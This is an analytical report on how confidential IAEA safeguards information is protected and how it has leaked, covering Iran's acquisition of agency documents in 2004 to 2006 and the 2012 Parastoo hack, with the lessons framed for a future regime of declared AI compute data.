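# Breaches and leaks of confidential IAEA safeguards information, and what they imply for declared AI compute data

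## What the IAEA knows about states and how it must protect it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether countries with nuclear programmes keep their uranium and plutonium out of weapons. These checks are called safeguards. States declare their nuclear material and facilities, and the agency tests the declarations by keeping accounts, sending inspectors and running cameras. Safeguards information is what the agency learns about a state in this way. The agency is legally required to keep most of it confidential, but some confidential material has reached outsiders. These breaches are relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because one way to govern advanced AI internationally would have states declare their AI chips and data centres to a monitoring body, which they would have to trust with that information.

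The IAEA grew out of a speech that US President Dwight Eisenhower gave to the United Nations in 1953. Its founding treaty, the Statute, took effect in July 1957. The agency is based in Vienna and has more than 170 member states, which all meet in a General Conference. A Board of Governors made up of 35 member states oversees safeguards and receives the Director General's confidential reports. The Director General leads the staff, called the Secretariat, which collects and checks safeguards information. Within the Secretariat, the Department of Safeguards handles the confidential information. Aparo, who headed the department at the time, wrote in *Meeting the challenge of nuclear verification* that more than 900 people from 95 countries were involved in its work.

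*Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, 2013) explains that safeguards require a state's consent, usually given through an agreement with the agency. Joining the IAEA does not by itself oblige a state to disclose anything. Most states consented because of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. They keep the right to civil nuclear energy, but other parties may sell them nuclear material and specialised equipment only if safeguards apply, so a state that wants to import reactor fuel has to show the IAEA its nuclear records.

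The resulting treaty between the state and the agency is called a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Many states also have an Additional Protocol, which gives the agency more information and access. If a state breaks its agreement, the Board can report it to the UN Security Council.

### What the agency holds, and who could misuse it

Most of the information is bookkeeping. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), states were then sending around 700,000 accounting entries a year. The number has probably grown since, because the agency had added 136 facilities and other locations in the previous five years. The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms (2022) describes the main forms. An inventory change report identifies each batch of material that moved, the date, and the areas that sent and received it. A physical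 inventory listing itemises every batch present. Some plants also file "mailbox" declarations, which are near-real-time data on receipts and shipments that let inspectors arrive at short notice and know what they should find. A thief could learn from such records where material is and in what form. A rival government could estimate how quickly a state might turn its stock into a weapon, and a commercial competitor could learn a fuel plant's output.

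States submit design information for each nuclear facility. Those with an Additional Protocol also provide a map of each nuclear site, describe every building on it, and declare their nuclear research, uranium mines, exports of listed equipment and plans for the next ten years. Engineers in a country building its own enrichment plant (a plant that raises the share of uranium's fissile isotope) would want the technical drawings, while military planners would want the map and the list of what each building is used for.

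Inspectors then add their own measurements, laboratory results from samples, and calculations of whether all of a plant's nuclear material is accounted for. Some of these findings are provisional, because the agency normally sends a state its inspection results within about 60 days, sometimes before it has finished evaluating them. An adversary who obtained them could publicise an odd reading before the state had explained it.

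The Secretariat also writes documents that it has reason to keep from the inspected state. For each state with a safeguards agreement, a State Evaluation Group studies how that state could acquire material for a bomb and drafts a yearly plan of checks. The IAEA designs its routine inspections to have a 90, 50 or 20 per cent chance of detecting a diversion, depending on the material and the purpose of the visit. A government that meant to cheat would benefit considerably from knowing where each probability applied.

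The IAEA also collects footage from cameras in nuclear facilities, which staff review in Vienna. Some monitoring equipment sends its data there remotely. Footage can show the layout of a hall, the equipment in it, the working routine and the faces of employees. An intelligence service could use it to identify people, and a saboteur could use it to learn when a room is empty.

The agency's records on its staff and outside experts are not, strictly speaking, safeguards information. Governments already know some of the names, because the Director General proposes each inspector to the states where that person will work, and a state can refuse. But a hostile intelligence service can use a list of contact details for staff and experts to choose whom to recruit, impersonate or threaten.

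The last kind is what the agency calls third party information, which a state, an organisation or an individual volunteers about another state. It includes reports of refused export orders, which the agency was receiving at a rate of about 150 a year in 2014, and material that governments gather through "national means", the diplomatic term for intelligence. Third party information is a very small part of the total. The IAEA told its Board that some of it had proved accurate and some had lacked credibility, so a supplier may well have an agenda. If the inspected state obtained such a file, it could identify the informant or the intercepted message behind it.

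A State Evaluation Group has to read all these kinds of information together to check whether they agree, so its file on a state is more useful to a spy than any single report in it.

### The legal duties

Iran collected most of the relevant texts in a letter to the Director General, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). Iran was making a complaint, so its interpretations need to be read with care. Its quotations are more reliable, and its quotation of the Additional Protocol's confidentiality article matches the model text.

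The IAEA's oldest confidentiality duty comes from Article VII.F of its Statute, which forbids the Director General and staff to disclose "any industrial secret or other confidential information" that they learn through their official work. The same article forbids them to take instructions from anyone outside the agency.

A safeguards agreement extends the duty to the agency as an institution. In Iran's agreement, which carries the document number INFCIRC/214, the rule is Article 5, and it has two parts:

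- Article 5(a) requires the agency to take "every precaution" to keep safe the business and industrial secrets it learns, along with anything else confidential.
- Article 5(b) forbids it to publish what it obtains under the agreement, or to pass it to any state, organisation or person. It may give specific information to the Board and to staff who need it for safeguards work, but only as far as the agency's task requires. It may publish summarised information on nuclear material if the Board so decides and the states directly concerned agree.

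On a plain reading, 5(a) requires precautions, so a successful hack would not by itself put the agency in violation. That would depend on how good its defences had been. Passing a file to a foreign government, however, would violate the ban in 5(b). The consent requirement is also stricter than the agency's earlier rules. Under its rules of the 1960s, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), the Board could publish summarised lists of safeguarded items on its own authority.

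Article 15 of the Additional Protocol goes further and requires a "stringent regime" against disclosure. The regime must include principles for handling confidential information, conditions of employment that protect it, and procedures for actual or alleged breaches. The Board must approve the regime and review it periodically.

Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, trace the origin of Article 15. The Secretariat's first two drafts contained no such provision. States pressed for one because the protocol would make them hand over much more information. Spain asked for text on the agency's own responsibility after a leak. Germany proposed that every member state treat a breach by an agency employee as a violation of its national secrecy laws. South Korea suggested an independent commission to enforce the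 rules. None of these proposals made it into Article 15. The negotiators accepted the Secretariat's argument that practical measures did not belong in a treaty because they would need constant updating. The agency must therefore have a procedure for breaches, but the Secretariat and the Board decide what it is and whom it covers. In 2010 Rosenthal and colleagues knew of no case in which the agency had violated its duty of confidentiality.

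Staff Regulation 1.06, in the 2002 version that Iran quotes, binds employees even after they leave the agency. They may not give unpublished information to any person or government except in the course of their duties or with the Director General's authorisation. They also may not use it for private advantage, or publish anything based on it without his written approval. By 2014 everyone the agency employed had to sign a confidentiality undertaking before seeing any of its information, and again on departure. The rules are weakest on enforcement. During the protocol talks Brazil raised the difficulty of prosecuting inspectors who had already left, and the Secretariat responded to concerns about leaks by saying it was considering adding penalty clauses to the staff regulations.

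### The 1997 confidentiality regime

The IAEA spent most of 1997 settling the confidentiality regime that Article 15 requires. In February the Secretariat sent the Board a paper, GOV/2897. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997) records that the Board "generally endorsed" it in March. Members had suggested so many improvements that there was wide support for a supplement written with the advice of outside experts. The experts met in November. A week later the Secretariat issued the supplement as GOV/2959, and the Board adopted it.

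According to Iran's letter, the two papers start from the principle that spreading knowledge about peaceful nuclear energy is one of the agency's basic jobs, so secrecy is a limit on its normal practice. That limit applies mainly to safeguards, though even some safeguards information can be public. A state may ask the agency to classify a particular document as "safeguards confidential", and the agency may not declassify it without that state's consent. The papers also restate the obligations of current and former staff. The Secretariat issued further papers in 1998, 1999 and 2002.

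The IAEA told its Board in 2014 that the Department of Safeguards kept classified paper in safes inside secure offices, encrypted its laptops and memory sticks, and logged all activity on its systems. The department also ran a computer network separate from the agency's general one. GovAtom, the restricted website through which member states receive documents, was on the general network. When the Secretariat posted a report for governments there, any findings in it had therefore left the better-guarded system.

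### Minimum collection, need to know, and designs that stay at home

Some of the protection comes from limiting what the agency collects, because information it never holds cannot be stolen from it. Article 8 of Iran's agreement allows the agency to require only the minimum information it needs for its task. For example, under the Additional Protocol, a state declares where each uranium mine is, whether it is operating and roughly how much it could produce in a year, but reports actual production only as a national total. The agency can ask for the output of an individual mine, but the state does not have to provide detailed accounts of the material.

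Secretariat staff may see safeguards information only if their official safeguards duties require it. In environmental sampling, for example, inspectors wipe surfaces inside a plant, and laboratories check the wipes for traces of undeclared work. When the IAEA introduced this method in the 1990s, it adopted guidelines that keep the samples anonymous throughout the analysis. Analysts can measure particles without knowing whose plant they came from, and a leak from the laboratory would reveal the measurements but not the country. Anonymity limits how many people know a sample's origin, but someone in the Secretariat still has to match each result to its plant.

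A state can insist that the agency examine particularly sensitive designs on the state's own territory. The state need not hand over a copy, provided that it keeps the designs readily available for another look. For example, inspectors at a plant that enriches uranium in gas centrifuges could study the drawings in an office there, work out where seals and cameras should go, and leave the drawings behind. This would help protect centrifuge technology, which is commercially valuable and also useful to anyone who wants a bomb. However, analysts in Vienna cannot recheck a detail without travelling, and the agency must make sure that the state brings out the same drawings next time.

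The IAEA also has a special routine for inspecting the centrifuge halls of enrichment plants. Inspectors get in at short notice to look, measure, take samples and apply seals, under arrangements meant to protect the enrichment technology. The Additional Protocol has a more general version, managed access, which lets a state shield information whose disclosure could spread weapons technology, weaken physical security or expose commercial secrets. Rosenthal and colleagues found that the negotiating record clearly lets the state decide which information is commercially sensitive and the agency decide which activities it needs to carry out. The state cannot use secrecy to override that need. The negotiators refused to list "classified" information as a ground for managed access because they found the category too vague.

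States can add their own controls. A rule of the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, requires plant operators to show an IAEA representative classified material relevant to a visit once the NRC has authorised the disclosure in writing.

### Secrecy against the duty to report

The IAEA has to share some of this information, because safeguards exist to assure other governments that a state is keeping its commitments. In uneventful years, the Secretariat needs to disclose little detail. The Director General gives the Board an annual report on safeguards, and the Board authorises publication of a summary. Rosenthal and colleagues note that the annual reports covered the results of Additional Protocols only in general terms, without results for individual states.

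But when a state is under suspicion, the Board may have to decide whether it has broken its agreement and whether to send the case to the Security Council. For that, the Board needs quantities, places and dates, not just the Secretariat's conclusions. The exception in Article 5 is therefore likely to permit the most disclosure when disclosure would hurt the state most, and the 35 governments on the Board may include that state's adversaries. The agreement allows disclosure only "to the extent necessary", but the Secretariat has to judge what is necessary each time it drafts a report. Iran maintains that the Secretariat has disclosed far too much. However, a state under suspicion has an interest in reports with little detail, so its objection alone is weak evidence that it is right.

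Control over confidential information weakens again after a Board report is delivered. Article VII.F and the staff regulations bind the Director General and the Secretariat's employees, but not the diplomats who read the report at their missions.

Intelligence from other states creates a similar problem in the opposite direction. When it raises a question, the agency always takes this up first with the state concerned. To get a useful answer, the agency has to reveal some of what it has heard, and each detail may help that state identify the source.

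### Breaches, leaks and the strength of the evidence

In this report, a *breach* happens when someone obtains confidential information without permission, for instance an intruder who copies files from a server. A *leak* happens when someone who has permission to hold the information passes it to someone who does not. An inspector who secretly works for a foreign service and hands over a file has therefore leaked it, although Article 15 would count both as breaches of confidentiality. The two need different defences. Encryption and a separate network can keep an intruder out, but they do much less to stop a colleague with a valid password. A report that the Secretariat properly sends to the Board is neither a breach nor a leak, even when the state concerned thinks it too detailed.

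The facts needed to tell a leak from an authorized release are often missing. The agency's 2014 paper is marked "For official use only", yet it was on a public website by September of that year. This was a leak if an official passed the paper on without permission, but not if the Board had released it.

The evidence about such incidents comes in three grades. A fact is *confirmed by the agency* when the IAEA has publicly acknowledged it. The confirmation covers only what the statement says, and the IAEA has reason to word its statements narrowly because it depends on the trust of states. A fact is *documented by others* when someone outside the agency has published material that third parties can examine, such as the files themselves or a technical analysis of an attack. A claim is *alleged* when a government or a person asserts it without such material. It may still be true, since governments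 often hold evidence they will not show. One incident can involve all three grades. For example, the agency may confirm that files left a server, an outside analyst may document what was in them, and a state may allege who used them and for what.

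## IAEA documents found in Iran's nuclear archive

In the mid-2000s, Iranian officials were apparently reading confidential IAEA papers about the agency's investigation of Iran. The evidence comes mostly from files that Israel took from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. In 2025 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had held confidential agency documents, but Iran calls the accusation slander. Because the papers were about Iran, its access to them mainly harmed the agency's ability to test what Iran told it, rather than the secrecy of Iran's own data.

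The IAEA began investigating Iran's undeclared nuclear work in 2002. At the time, Iran was running the Amad Plan, a military programme to build five nuclear weapons that missiles could carry. US intelligence agencies and the IAEA have concluded that Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003. Iran insists that its nuclear work has always been peaceful.

### From a Tehran warehouse to the press

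Agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, broke into the warehouse on the night of 31 January 2018. They spent six and a half hours cutting through safes and left with 55,000 pages and 183 compact discs, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2019), a Washington think tank that favours pressure on Iran. The discs held roughly another 55,000 files, according to Israeli statements reported by the Institute for Science and International Security (2018), a Washington research group. Israeli officials thought the stolen material was about a fifth of the archive. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu unveiled it that April in a speech, which his office published as *PM Netanyahu presents conclusive proof of Iranian secret nuclear weapons program* (2018).

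The IAEA papers in the haul became public only four years later, on 25 May 2022, when Norman and Rasmussen wrote about them in The Wall Street Journal (*Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes*). They reported that Iranian military and nuclear officials had obtained confidential IAEA reports between 2004 and 2006, written notes on them, and discussed responses that included falsifying company records and clearing sites before inspectors came. The newspaper got the documents from a Middle Eastern intelligence agency whose country opposes Iran's nuclear programme, according to The Times of Israel (*Iran said to have utilized confidential IAEA papers to cover up its nuclear activity*). Neither the IAEA nor Iranian officials would comment.

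Iran's foreign minister, Hossein Amir-Abdollahian, dismissed the allegations as lies. On 31 May the Israeli prime minister, Naftali Bennett, responded by publishing some of the material. His tweet linked to eight files in English and Persian, along with photographs (AFP, *Israel accuses Iran of stealing documents from UN nuclear watchdog*, 2022).

### What the files contained

The file described in most detail concerns Arak, the site of Iran's heavy-water project. Heavy-water reactors can run on natural uranium and produce plutonium that a state could use in a bomb. The Times of Israel, summarising the Journal, reported that Iran's intelligence service gave officials three days' warning to prepare for an IAEA inspection there. Those warned included Ali Shamkhani, one of Iran's most senior defence officials. An IAEA document that reached the officials on 19 May 2004 set out what the agency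 knew about the site and 18 questions it planned to ask.

The Associated Press's *Israel says Iran spied on nuclear inspectors 2 decades ago* (2022) describes an Iranian intelligence memo from about two decades earlier that accompanied "27 pages of classified IAEA documents". The memo's writer said the service had "obtained" them "using intelligence methods". This is probably the same package, although the two news organisations disagree on whether the inspectors were to visit the heavy-water plant or the reactor.

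A second memo, from 2006, contains a Persian translation of what its writer called a "highly confidential agency report" on the "green salt" project. Green salt is uranium tetrafluoride, which is made while converting uranium ore into the gas that enrichment plants use. The United States had alleged that the project linked Iran's uranium work to high explosives tests and the design of a missile warhead. Iranian officials could have learned from such a report how much of this allegation had reached the agency. They might also have worked out where it came from, which is the danger with all third party information.

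The handwritten notes are the best evidence of what officials did with the papers. Bennett read one aloud in a statement published by the Israeli Prime Minister's Office, *PM Bennett on Iranian FM's remarks in Davos* (2022). In it, Iran's then defence minister told Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the physicist who led the Amad Plan, that the IAEA would ask "sooner or later" and that they would need "a comprehensive cover story". In another set of notes, an official wanted someone to change the date on which a mining company had closed. He wrote that the IAEA would be asking about it and that "we must hurry".

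### What a state gains from seeing the questions first

An inspector's question is a good test of honesty only if the person answering cannot tell which answers the inspector can check. Suppose the IAEA knows of ten imported vacuum pumps, but the state bought thirty. If the agency asks an open question about pumps, officials have to guess how much to admit. But if they have already seen the agency's file, they can declare ten, and their answer will match everything the inspectors know. The agency may then trust them more, because they volunteered something it could confirm.

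David Albright, a former weapons inspector who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, described this advantage to the Journal. He said Iran could admit what the agency already knew, give up what it would probably discover anyway, and concentrate on hiding the rest (quoted in Israel Hayom, *Iran used confidential IAEA reports to mislead agency*, 2022).

Advance notice also gives officials time to make their evidence consistent. They can brief everyone the inspectors are likely to interview and prepare documents to support their answers before anyone asks for them. At a physical site, they can take away equipment, scrub surfaces or remove soil so that inspectors find less in environmental samples.

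Iran's practical gain is harder to judge. The inspectors were going to ask Iran the 18 questions anyway, so seeing them early gained Iran a few days. The details of what the agency knew were probably more useful, because inspectors would not normally volunteer them.

The evidence that Iran used the papers to clear sites is also fairly weak. The best-known early case is Lavisan-Shian, a former headquarters of the weapons programme in Tehran. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) dates the clearance there to late 2003 and early 2004. That was before the Arak document of May 2004, the earliest stolen paper with a published date. Iran says the city needed the land for a road. When inspectors got in that June, in 2004, they could not take useful environmental samples. At Marivan, a site for testing explosives, the same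 analysis describes Iran razing buildings after the IAEA formally asked for access in 2019, a request that would have been enough to warn Iran.

### The mining company that closed twice

The altered closing date was part of the most fully documented deception in the archive, which concerned Gchine (also spelled Gachin), a uranium mine and mill in southern Iran. The mill turned ore into yellowcake, the concentrate from which a country makes reactor fuel or, after much more processing, material for weapons. According to *Gchine Coverup Part 3* (Albright and Burkhard, 2022), the defence ministry had built Gchine for the Amad Plan.

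In 2003, while inspectors were investigating Iran's undeclared enrichment work, Iranian leaders decided to present Gchine as a civilian project. According to a record of their decisions, they began transferring it to the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, the civilian nuclear agency, on 18 March 2003. They also needed a civilian contractor that could plausibly have built the plant. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Anatomy of Iran's Deception and How Iran Benefited* describes how they considered several candidates and chose Kimia Maadan. Iran then included Gchine in the declarations it gave the IAEA on 21 May 2004.

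Iran told the IAEA that Kimia Maadan had worked on the plant under a three-year contract until June 2003, when the contract ended and the company stopped work because of financial problems. Iran said that its civilian nuclear agency then took over. It also said that the company had left the official register on 8 June 2003, and supplied a document to support this. The IAEA summarised Iran's account in a February 2008 report.

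*Gchine Coverup* (Albright and Burkhard, 2020) reproduces a page from the archive that contradicts it. The page is a stamped notice of the company's dissolution, with a typed date of 7 February 2002. Above that date, someone has written 8 June 2003 in blue ink. In the Iranian calendar, the dates are 18/11/80 and 18/3/82, so the writer changed only the month and year. The earlier date would have been awkward for Iran because it left more than a year in which the supposed contractor no longer existed and the civilian agency had not yet taken over.

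Albright and Burkhard then checked which date was genuine. Iran numbers its legal announcements, and the typed notice is number 32/40479. In an official online database, they found another company's announcement from 7 February 2002 numbered 32/40478. Two announcements from 8 June 2003 were numbered 32/9117 and 32/9148. The numbering seems to restart each Iranian year, which begins in March, so a number above 40,000 fits February much better than June. These records, which Iran published itself, are strong evidence for the typed date.

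The notice is for a company named Kimia Maadan Natanz, which is probably but not certainly the one that Iran declared. Albright and Burkhard could not establish when the handwriting was added, and they had not seen the document that Iran gave the IAEA. They could not find the company's own announcement in the database, and they treat its absence as evidence against the later date because the database is supposed to cover 2003. I would not put much weight on that, since the database's coverage looks patchy.

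The notes released in 2022 show a motive for the change, since an official expected the IAEA to ask about the date. However, neither Albright and Burkhard nor the Associated Press identifies a stolen IAEA paper that raised the question. An official could have anticipated it without any espionage, because inspectors who hear of a new mine will ask who built it. Norman and Rasmussen draw a closer connection, reporting that the officials who annotated the IAEA papers also discussed falsifying company records. The forgery is therefore better established than the stolen papers' role in it.

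### The IAEA's finding and Iran's denial

In November 2024 the IAEA's Board asked the Director General, Rafael Grossi, for a full account of the unresolved questions about Iran's nuclear work. He delivered it on 31 May 2025 as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (GOV/2025/25). In paragraph 60 the agency wrote that it had "conclusive evidence of highly confidential documents belonging to the Agency" in Iran's possession, and that Iran had "actively collected and analyzed" them. It warned that this cast doubt on Iran's willingness to cooperate and could undermine safeguards there. Reuters saw the confidential report and quoted the passage in a story NDTV published as *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*.

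This accused the state of seeking out and studying the papers, which went further than saying that some had turned up in Iran. According to Albright and colleagues, the papers included questions for upcoming inspections, and the agency did not discuss how Iran had got them. The detail about the questions matches the Arak document, but Albright had commented on the Journal's findings in 2022, so he may have been drawing on those.

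Grossi repeated the accusation in public on 9 June 2025. Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Calls on Iran to Urgently Cooperate to Prove Its Nuclear Program* (2025) quotes him saying that the matter "dates to a few years ago" and that the agency had determined "with all clarity" that Iranian authorities had its documents, "which is bad". A reporter asked whether the documents were originally Iranian and had been seized by Israel and given to the agency. Grossi replied "No" and added that the agency received documents from member states and also made its own assessments.

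He may have meant that the evidence did not come from Israel's haul, or he may have been correcting the premise that the documents were Iranian, since the complaint was that they belonged to the IAEA. The rest of his reply fits either reading because Israel is a member state. "A few years ago" is an odd description of 2004, but it could refer to when the agency found out, or it could mean that Iran obtained more documents later.

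Iran had already responded on 3 June in a note that the IAEA circulated as INFCIRC/1297, *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In paragraph 27, Iran called the language of paragraph 60 "slanderous", complained that the agency had presented no "substantiated proof or document", and demanded that it withdraw the accusation. Elsewhere, Iran dismissed information from Israel as forged or unreliable.

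Iran's objection about proof is reasonable, because the agency made a serious accusation without showing its evidence. But Iran offered no explanation for the IAEA documents, though it did offer explanations for other matters in the same note. It blamed sabotage for the uranium particles that inspectors had found, and scrap-metal scavengers for a demolished building.

### How far the evidence can be trusted

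Almost everything publicly known about the 2004 to 2006 papers came through the intelligence service of Israel, Iran's main adversary. Israel chose which files to release, and did so while the United States was trying to revive a nuclear deal with Iran that Israel opposed. Yoel Guzansky, an Iran specialist at an Israeli research institute, told the Associated Press that the aim was probably to influence Washington. Iran has also used captured files for publicity. In June 2025, its intelligence minister promised to unveil a trove of Israeli documents, The Express Tribune reported. Even if all eight files from the Iranian archive are genuine, outsiders cannot tell from a selective release whether Iran had regular access to the IAEA's documents or got lucky a few times.

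Outside experts have had few opportunities to check for forgery. The Associated Press could not immediately authenticate the files that Bennett released. A Harvard team examined parts of the wider archive in Israel in January 2019. According to Kindler, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, two members said the team saw several originals but mostly copies, relied on translations, and had no authentication experts with it. But a former IAEA official told the Journal that the agency documents the newspaper had seen were authentic, and the announcement numbers in the Gchine case would have been hard for a forger to get right.

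The IAEA can check its own pages in the archive against the originals in its files, but a match would prove only that someone had obtained real IAEA documents. Israel could in principle have acquired the same pages and added them to the archive. The evidence that Iran had them in 2004 is in the Persian notes and memos. To test that evidence, the agency would need to examine the paper and handwriting or find facts in the notes that it could confirm elsewhere.

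How the IAEA reached its conclusion therefore matters. The agency has the whole archive, according to Albright and colleagues, so it could have compared the memos with thousands of other Iranian documents. If it relied on the Israeli files alone, its 2025 statement is an expert endorsement of the 2022 evidence. If it also had evidence from another member state or from its own work in Iran, there are two separate grounds for believing the accusation. The agency has not publicly explained what it relied on. Even so, its endorsement makes the accusation considerably more credible, because it was admitting an embarrassing failure to protect its own papers.

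How the documents left the agency is still not publicly known. "Intelligence methods" could mean recruiting an employee, intercepting a message, searching an inspector's luggage or getting the documents from a friendly diplomat in Vienna. A diplomat seems less likely in the Arak case, because the Secretariat would have little reason to send member states a list of questions for a coming inspection. Albright told the Journal that the affair was a serious breach of the agency's internal security, which is a reasonable judgement however it happened. But the remedy depends on the method, since encryption would not have stopped an employee who was entitled to read the questions.

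## The 2012 theft of experts' contact details

In November 2012, hackers published contact details, stolen from an IAEA server, for more than 100 experts who worked with the agency. The IAEA acknowledged the theft within two days and soon added that it was confident no safeguards information had been stolen. It was probably right, although the hackers claimed otherwise. But the hackers had also threatened to publish the experts' whereabouts, and most of the experts seem to have had nothing to do with inspections.

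### From 25 November to 6 December

The previously unknown group called itself Parastoo, Persian for "swallow". On 25 November, it posted a statement and a list of email addresses on Pastebin, a text-sharing site, and Cryptome, which publishes leaked documents. News reports disagree about the length of the list. Associated Press' *UN nuclear agency reports being hacked* (2012) gives more than 100 experts, MajorGeeks' *Hackers break into UN atomic agency* (2012) gives 150, and Washington Free Beacon's *Hacking the IAEA* gives nearly 200.

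Parastoo wanted the experts to sign a petition for an IAEA investigation of Dimona, a nuclear site in Israel's southern desert. Many outsiders believe that Israel makes material for nuclear weapons there, but Israel neither confirms nor denies having them. Israel has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation researcher, pointed out in Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Hacking* (2012) that the agency had no authority to investigate the site.

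The statement contained two threats, which news reports tended to merge. The first was against the experts. Parastoo wrote that if there were an accident at Dimona, people might consider them partners in crime, and it would publish the "whereabouts of every single one of these individuals" along with personal details. Lewis took this as a threat to anyone who did not sign. The second concerned the IAEA's own data. Parastoo said that the agency's critical information was safe with it, but that it could not guarantee this after "another sip of motorbike & magnet bomb cocktail" (quoted in DW's *Hackers steal atomic contacts*, 2012), a reference to the killing of Iranian nuclear scientists. Infosecurity Magazine's *UN nuclear agency compromised by anti-Israel hacktivists* reports that the group also said it had a "total backup" of the server and would release more.

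On 27 November the IAEA confirmed the theft. Its spokeswoman, Gill Tudor, said the agency "deeply regrets this publication of information stolen from ...", which it had shut down some time before. She added that its specialists had been working to remove a "possible vulnerability" in the server before the hack.

Yukiya Amano, then the Director General, said on Thursday 29 November that the theft had happened several months earlier. "We don't know everything", he said, but the agency was confident that nobody had stolen safeguards information, as NBC News' *Nuclear agency* reported.

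Parastoo answered within hours with a second statement, saying it was publishing more data to prove that it could reach "highly sensitive information". It said the data came from one of the agency's new servers. The IAEA declined to comment the next day, according to The Forward's *Hackers Claim To Have ‘Confidential’ IAEA Information*. Amano repeated his assurance in Washington on 6 December. He also said that there had been other attempts to break in, according to Reuters' *Recent hacking of U.N. nuclear agency not first attempt* (2012).

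### Whether the hackers had safeguards information

Washington Free Beacon's *IAEA Incursion* quotes Parastoo as saying the second release included "Confidential 'SafeGuard' Documents", satellite images, official letters and presentations. Yale Scientific's *Agency Attacked* adds that the release contained contact details for more agency employees.

The most specific material came from the Nuclear Data Section, which supplies reference data to physicists. Softpedia's *Hackers Publish Information from IAEA’s Nuclear Data Section* reports that the hackers posted a database's name, username and password, and described the flaw they had used to get in. If these details were genuine, the hackers had reached more than a list of email addresses. They might also have reached a server still in use, which would make Tudor's account of one old server incomplete. But a password to a physics database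 would not give access to the inspectors' files.

Both releases may have come from the same small part of the agency. Lewis recognised none of the names on the first list, so he looked up what some of the people did. As far as he could tell, they worked with the Nuclear Data Section's Atomic and Molecular Data Unit, which compiles measurements for fields such as fusion research.

Parastoo also listed more than 15 IAEA web domains it claimed to control. Softpedia's examples include a library, a discussion forum and what looks like a staff housing service, but not GovAtom, where member states read confidential reports. Anyone can compile a list of web addresses, so the list alone is poor evidence of control.

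Outside experts who looked at the release were unimpressed. Mark Hibbs of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Reuters it was not obvious to him that the satellite pictures contained confidential IAEA data. Lewis thought the stolen data concerned peaceful uses of nuclear energy. A Western diplomat said the material from the first theft included nothing from the agency's investigation of Iran, according to SecurityWeek's *Atomic Energy Agency*.

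The IAEA's confirmation covers the contact details in the first post, and the rest of what Parastoo said it held is an allegation. A later timeline by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, *Anti-Israel Hackers Parastoo Prepare for OpIsrael Anniversary* (2014), lists the second release as confirmed by officials through Reuters on 30 November. The Reuters story that The Forward carried does not support this, since it reported that the agency would not comment and that nobody could immediately verify the material.

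There is also a technical reason to believe Amano. If the Department of Safeguards already had its separate network in 2012, an intruder on a public web server would have needed a second, much harder break-in to reach inspection data. Parastoo was also trying to prove Amano wrong, so it had good reason to publish an unmistakable safeguards document if it had one. It could have been holding back its best material, as it said, but its later record makes that less likely.

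### What the group did next

Recorded Future's timeline, which runs to early February 2014, shows no further release of IAEA data. Parastoo had moved on to other targets, and in January 2013 it claimed a breach at the US Department of Energy. The department had lost data, but a trade magazine reported that Chinese hackers might have been responsible.

In February 2013 the group released files from IHS Jane's, a defence publisher. The group claimed to have taken 14 terabytes, including more than 450,000 customers' credit card records, according to SiliconANGLE's *Iranian Hacker Bullies VP Joe Biden, Credibly Threaten to Commandeer US Drones* (2013). The company replied that the stolen information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters came from books, magazines and websites it had already published (SiliconANGLE, *IHS Jane’s Says Stolen CBRN Information was Public Domain*,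 2013). The reply did not address the credit card records.

Parastoo's later claims had even less support. It said that it had hijacked a drone over Maryland and, eight months after an attack on a Californian electricity substation, that it had supported the attack. Recorded Future found no evidence for either claim. The group seems to have started with real but fairly harmless data and exaggerated what it had, so its claim to have a full copy of the IAEA server deserves little weight without the files.

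### Who was behind Parastoo

No one has publicly established who the hackers were. Amano would not say whether he suspected Iran, and noted that an Iranian-looking name did not mean the attack came from there. The owner of Cryptome said the people who posted the data had used anonymising software, so he could not locate them.

Some American specialists suspected Iran at once. *Did Iran’s Cyber-Army Hack Into the IAEA’s computers?* (Lake, 2012) raised the possibility that the theft was more than a prank, and Softpedia's *Iran Might Be Behind Attacks on IAEA, Experts Say* summarises the views Lake collected. Frank Cilluffo, who directed a homeland security institute at George Washington University, thought the culprit was Iran's Revolutionary Guard or someone who shared its aims, possibly a hired hacker. Bob Gourley, a former technology chief at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, thought sophisticated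 teams were responsible. But sources in Vienna told the German news agency dpa that the attack was "too clumsy" to be a government's.

Clumsiness does not rule out a government working through amateurs. Anderson and Sadjadpour (2018), in *Iran's Cyber Threat*, found that Tehran often hides its cyber operations behind proxies and often uses simple methods, but that researchers can frequently link these operations to Iran's security services through technical traces and careless mistakes. Nobody has published such a link for the IAEA theft. The closest is SiliconANGLE's finding that the website hosting the Jane's files used internet addresses registered to someone in Tehran, which is weak evidence of who broke into a server in Vienna.

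The most useful clue to Parastoo's identity is the wording of one of its statements. Flashpoint, a cybersecurity company, interviewed the group by email in December 2015. Its analysts had noticed that Persian passages in a recent Parastoo statement had appeared in August 2012 on RCE.ir, a defunct Iranian hacking forum. A security blogger had separately traced the group to a user of that forum. Parastoo said it knew the forum but would neither confirm nor deny a connection. It described itself as an "ideological cyber movement" of fewer than 30 people, formed around 2010, with no contract with any state.

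The copied text makes it fairly likely that Persian speakers wrote the statements, though someone else could have taken it from the forum. It does not show whether anyone gave the group orders, or who. The group denied state backing, but Flashpoint could not verify its answers, and a state-backed group would have denied it too.

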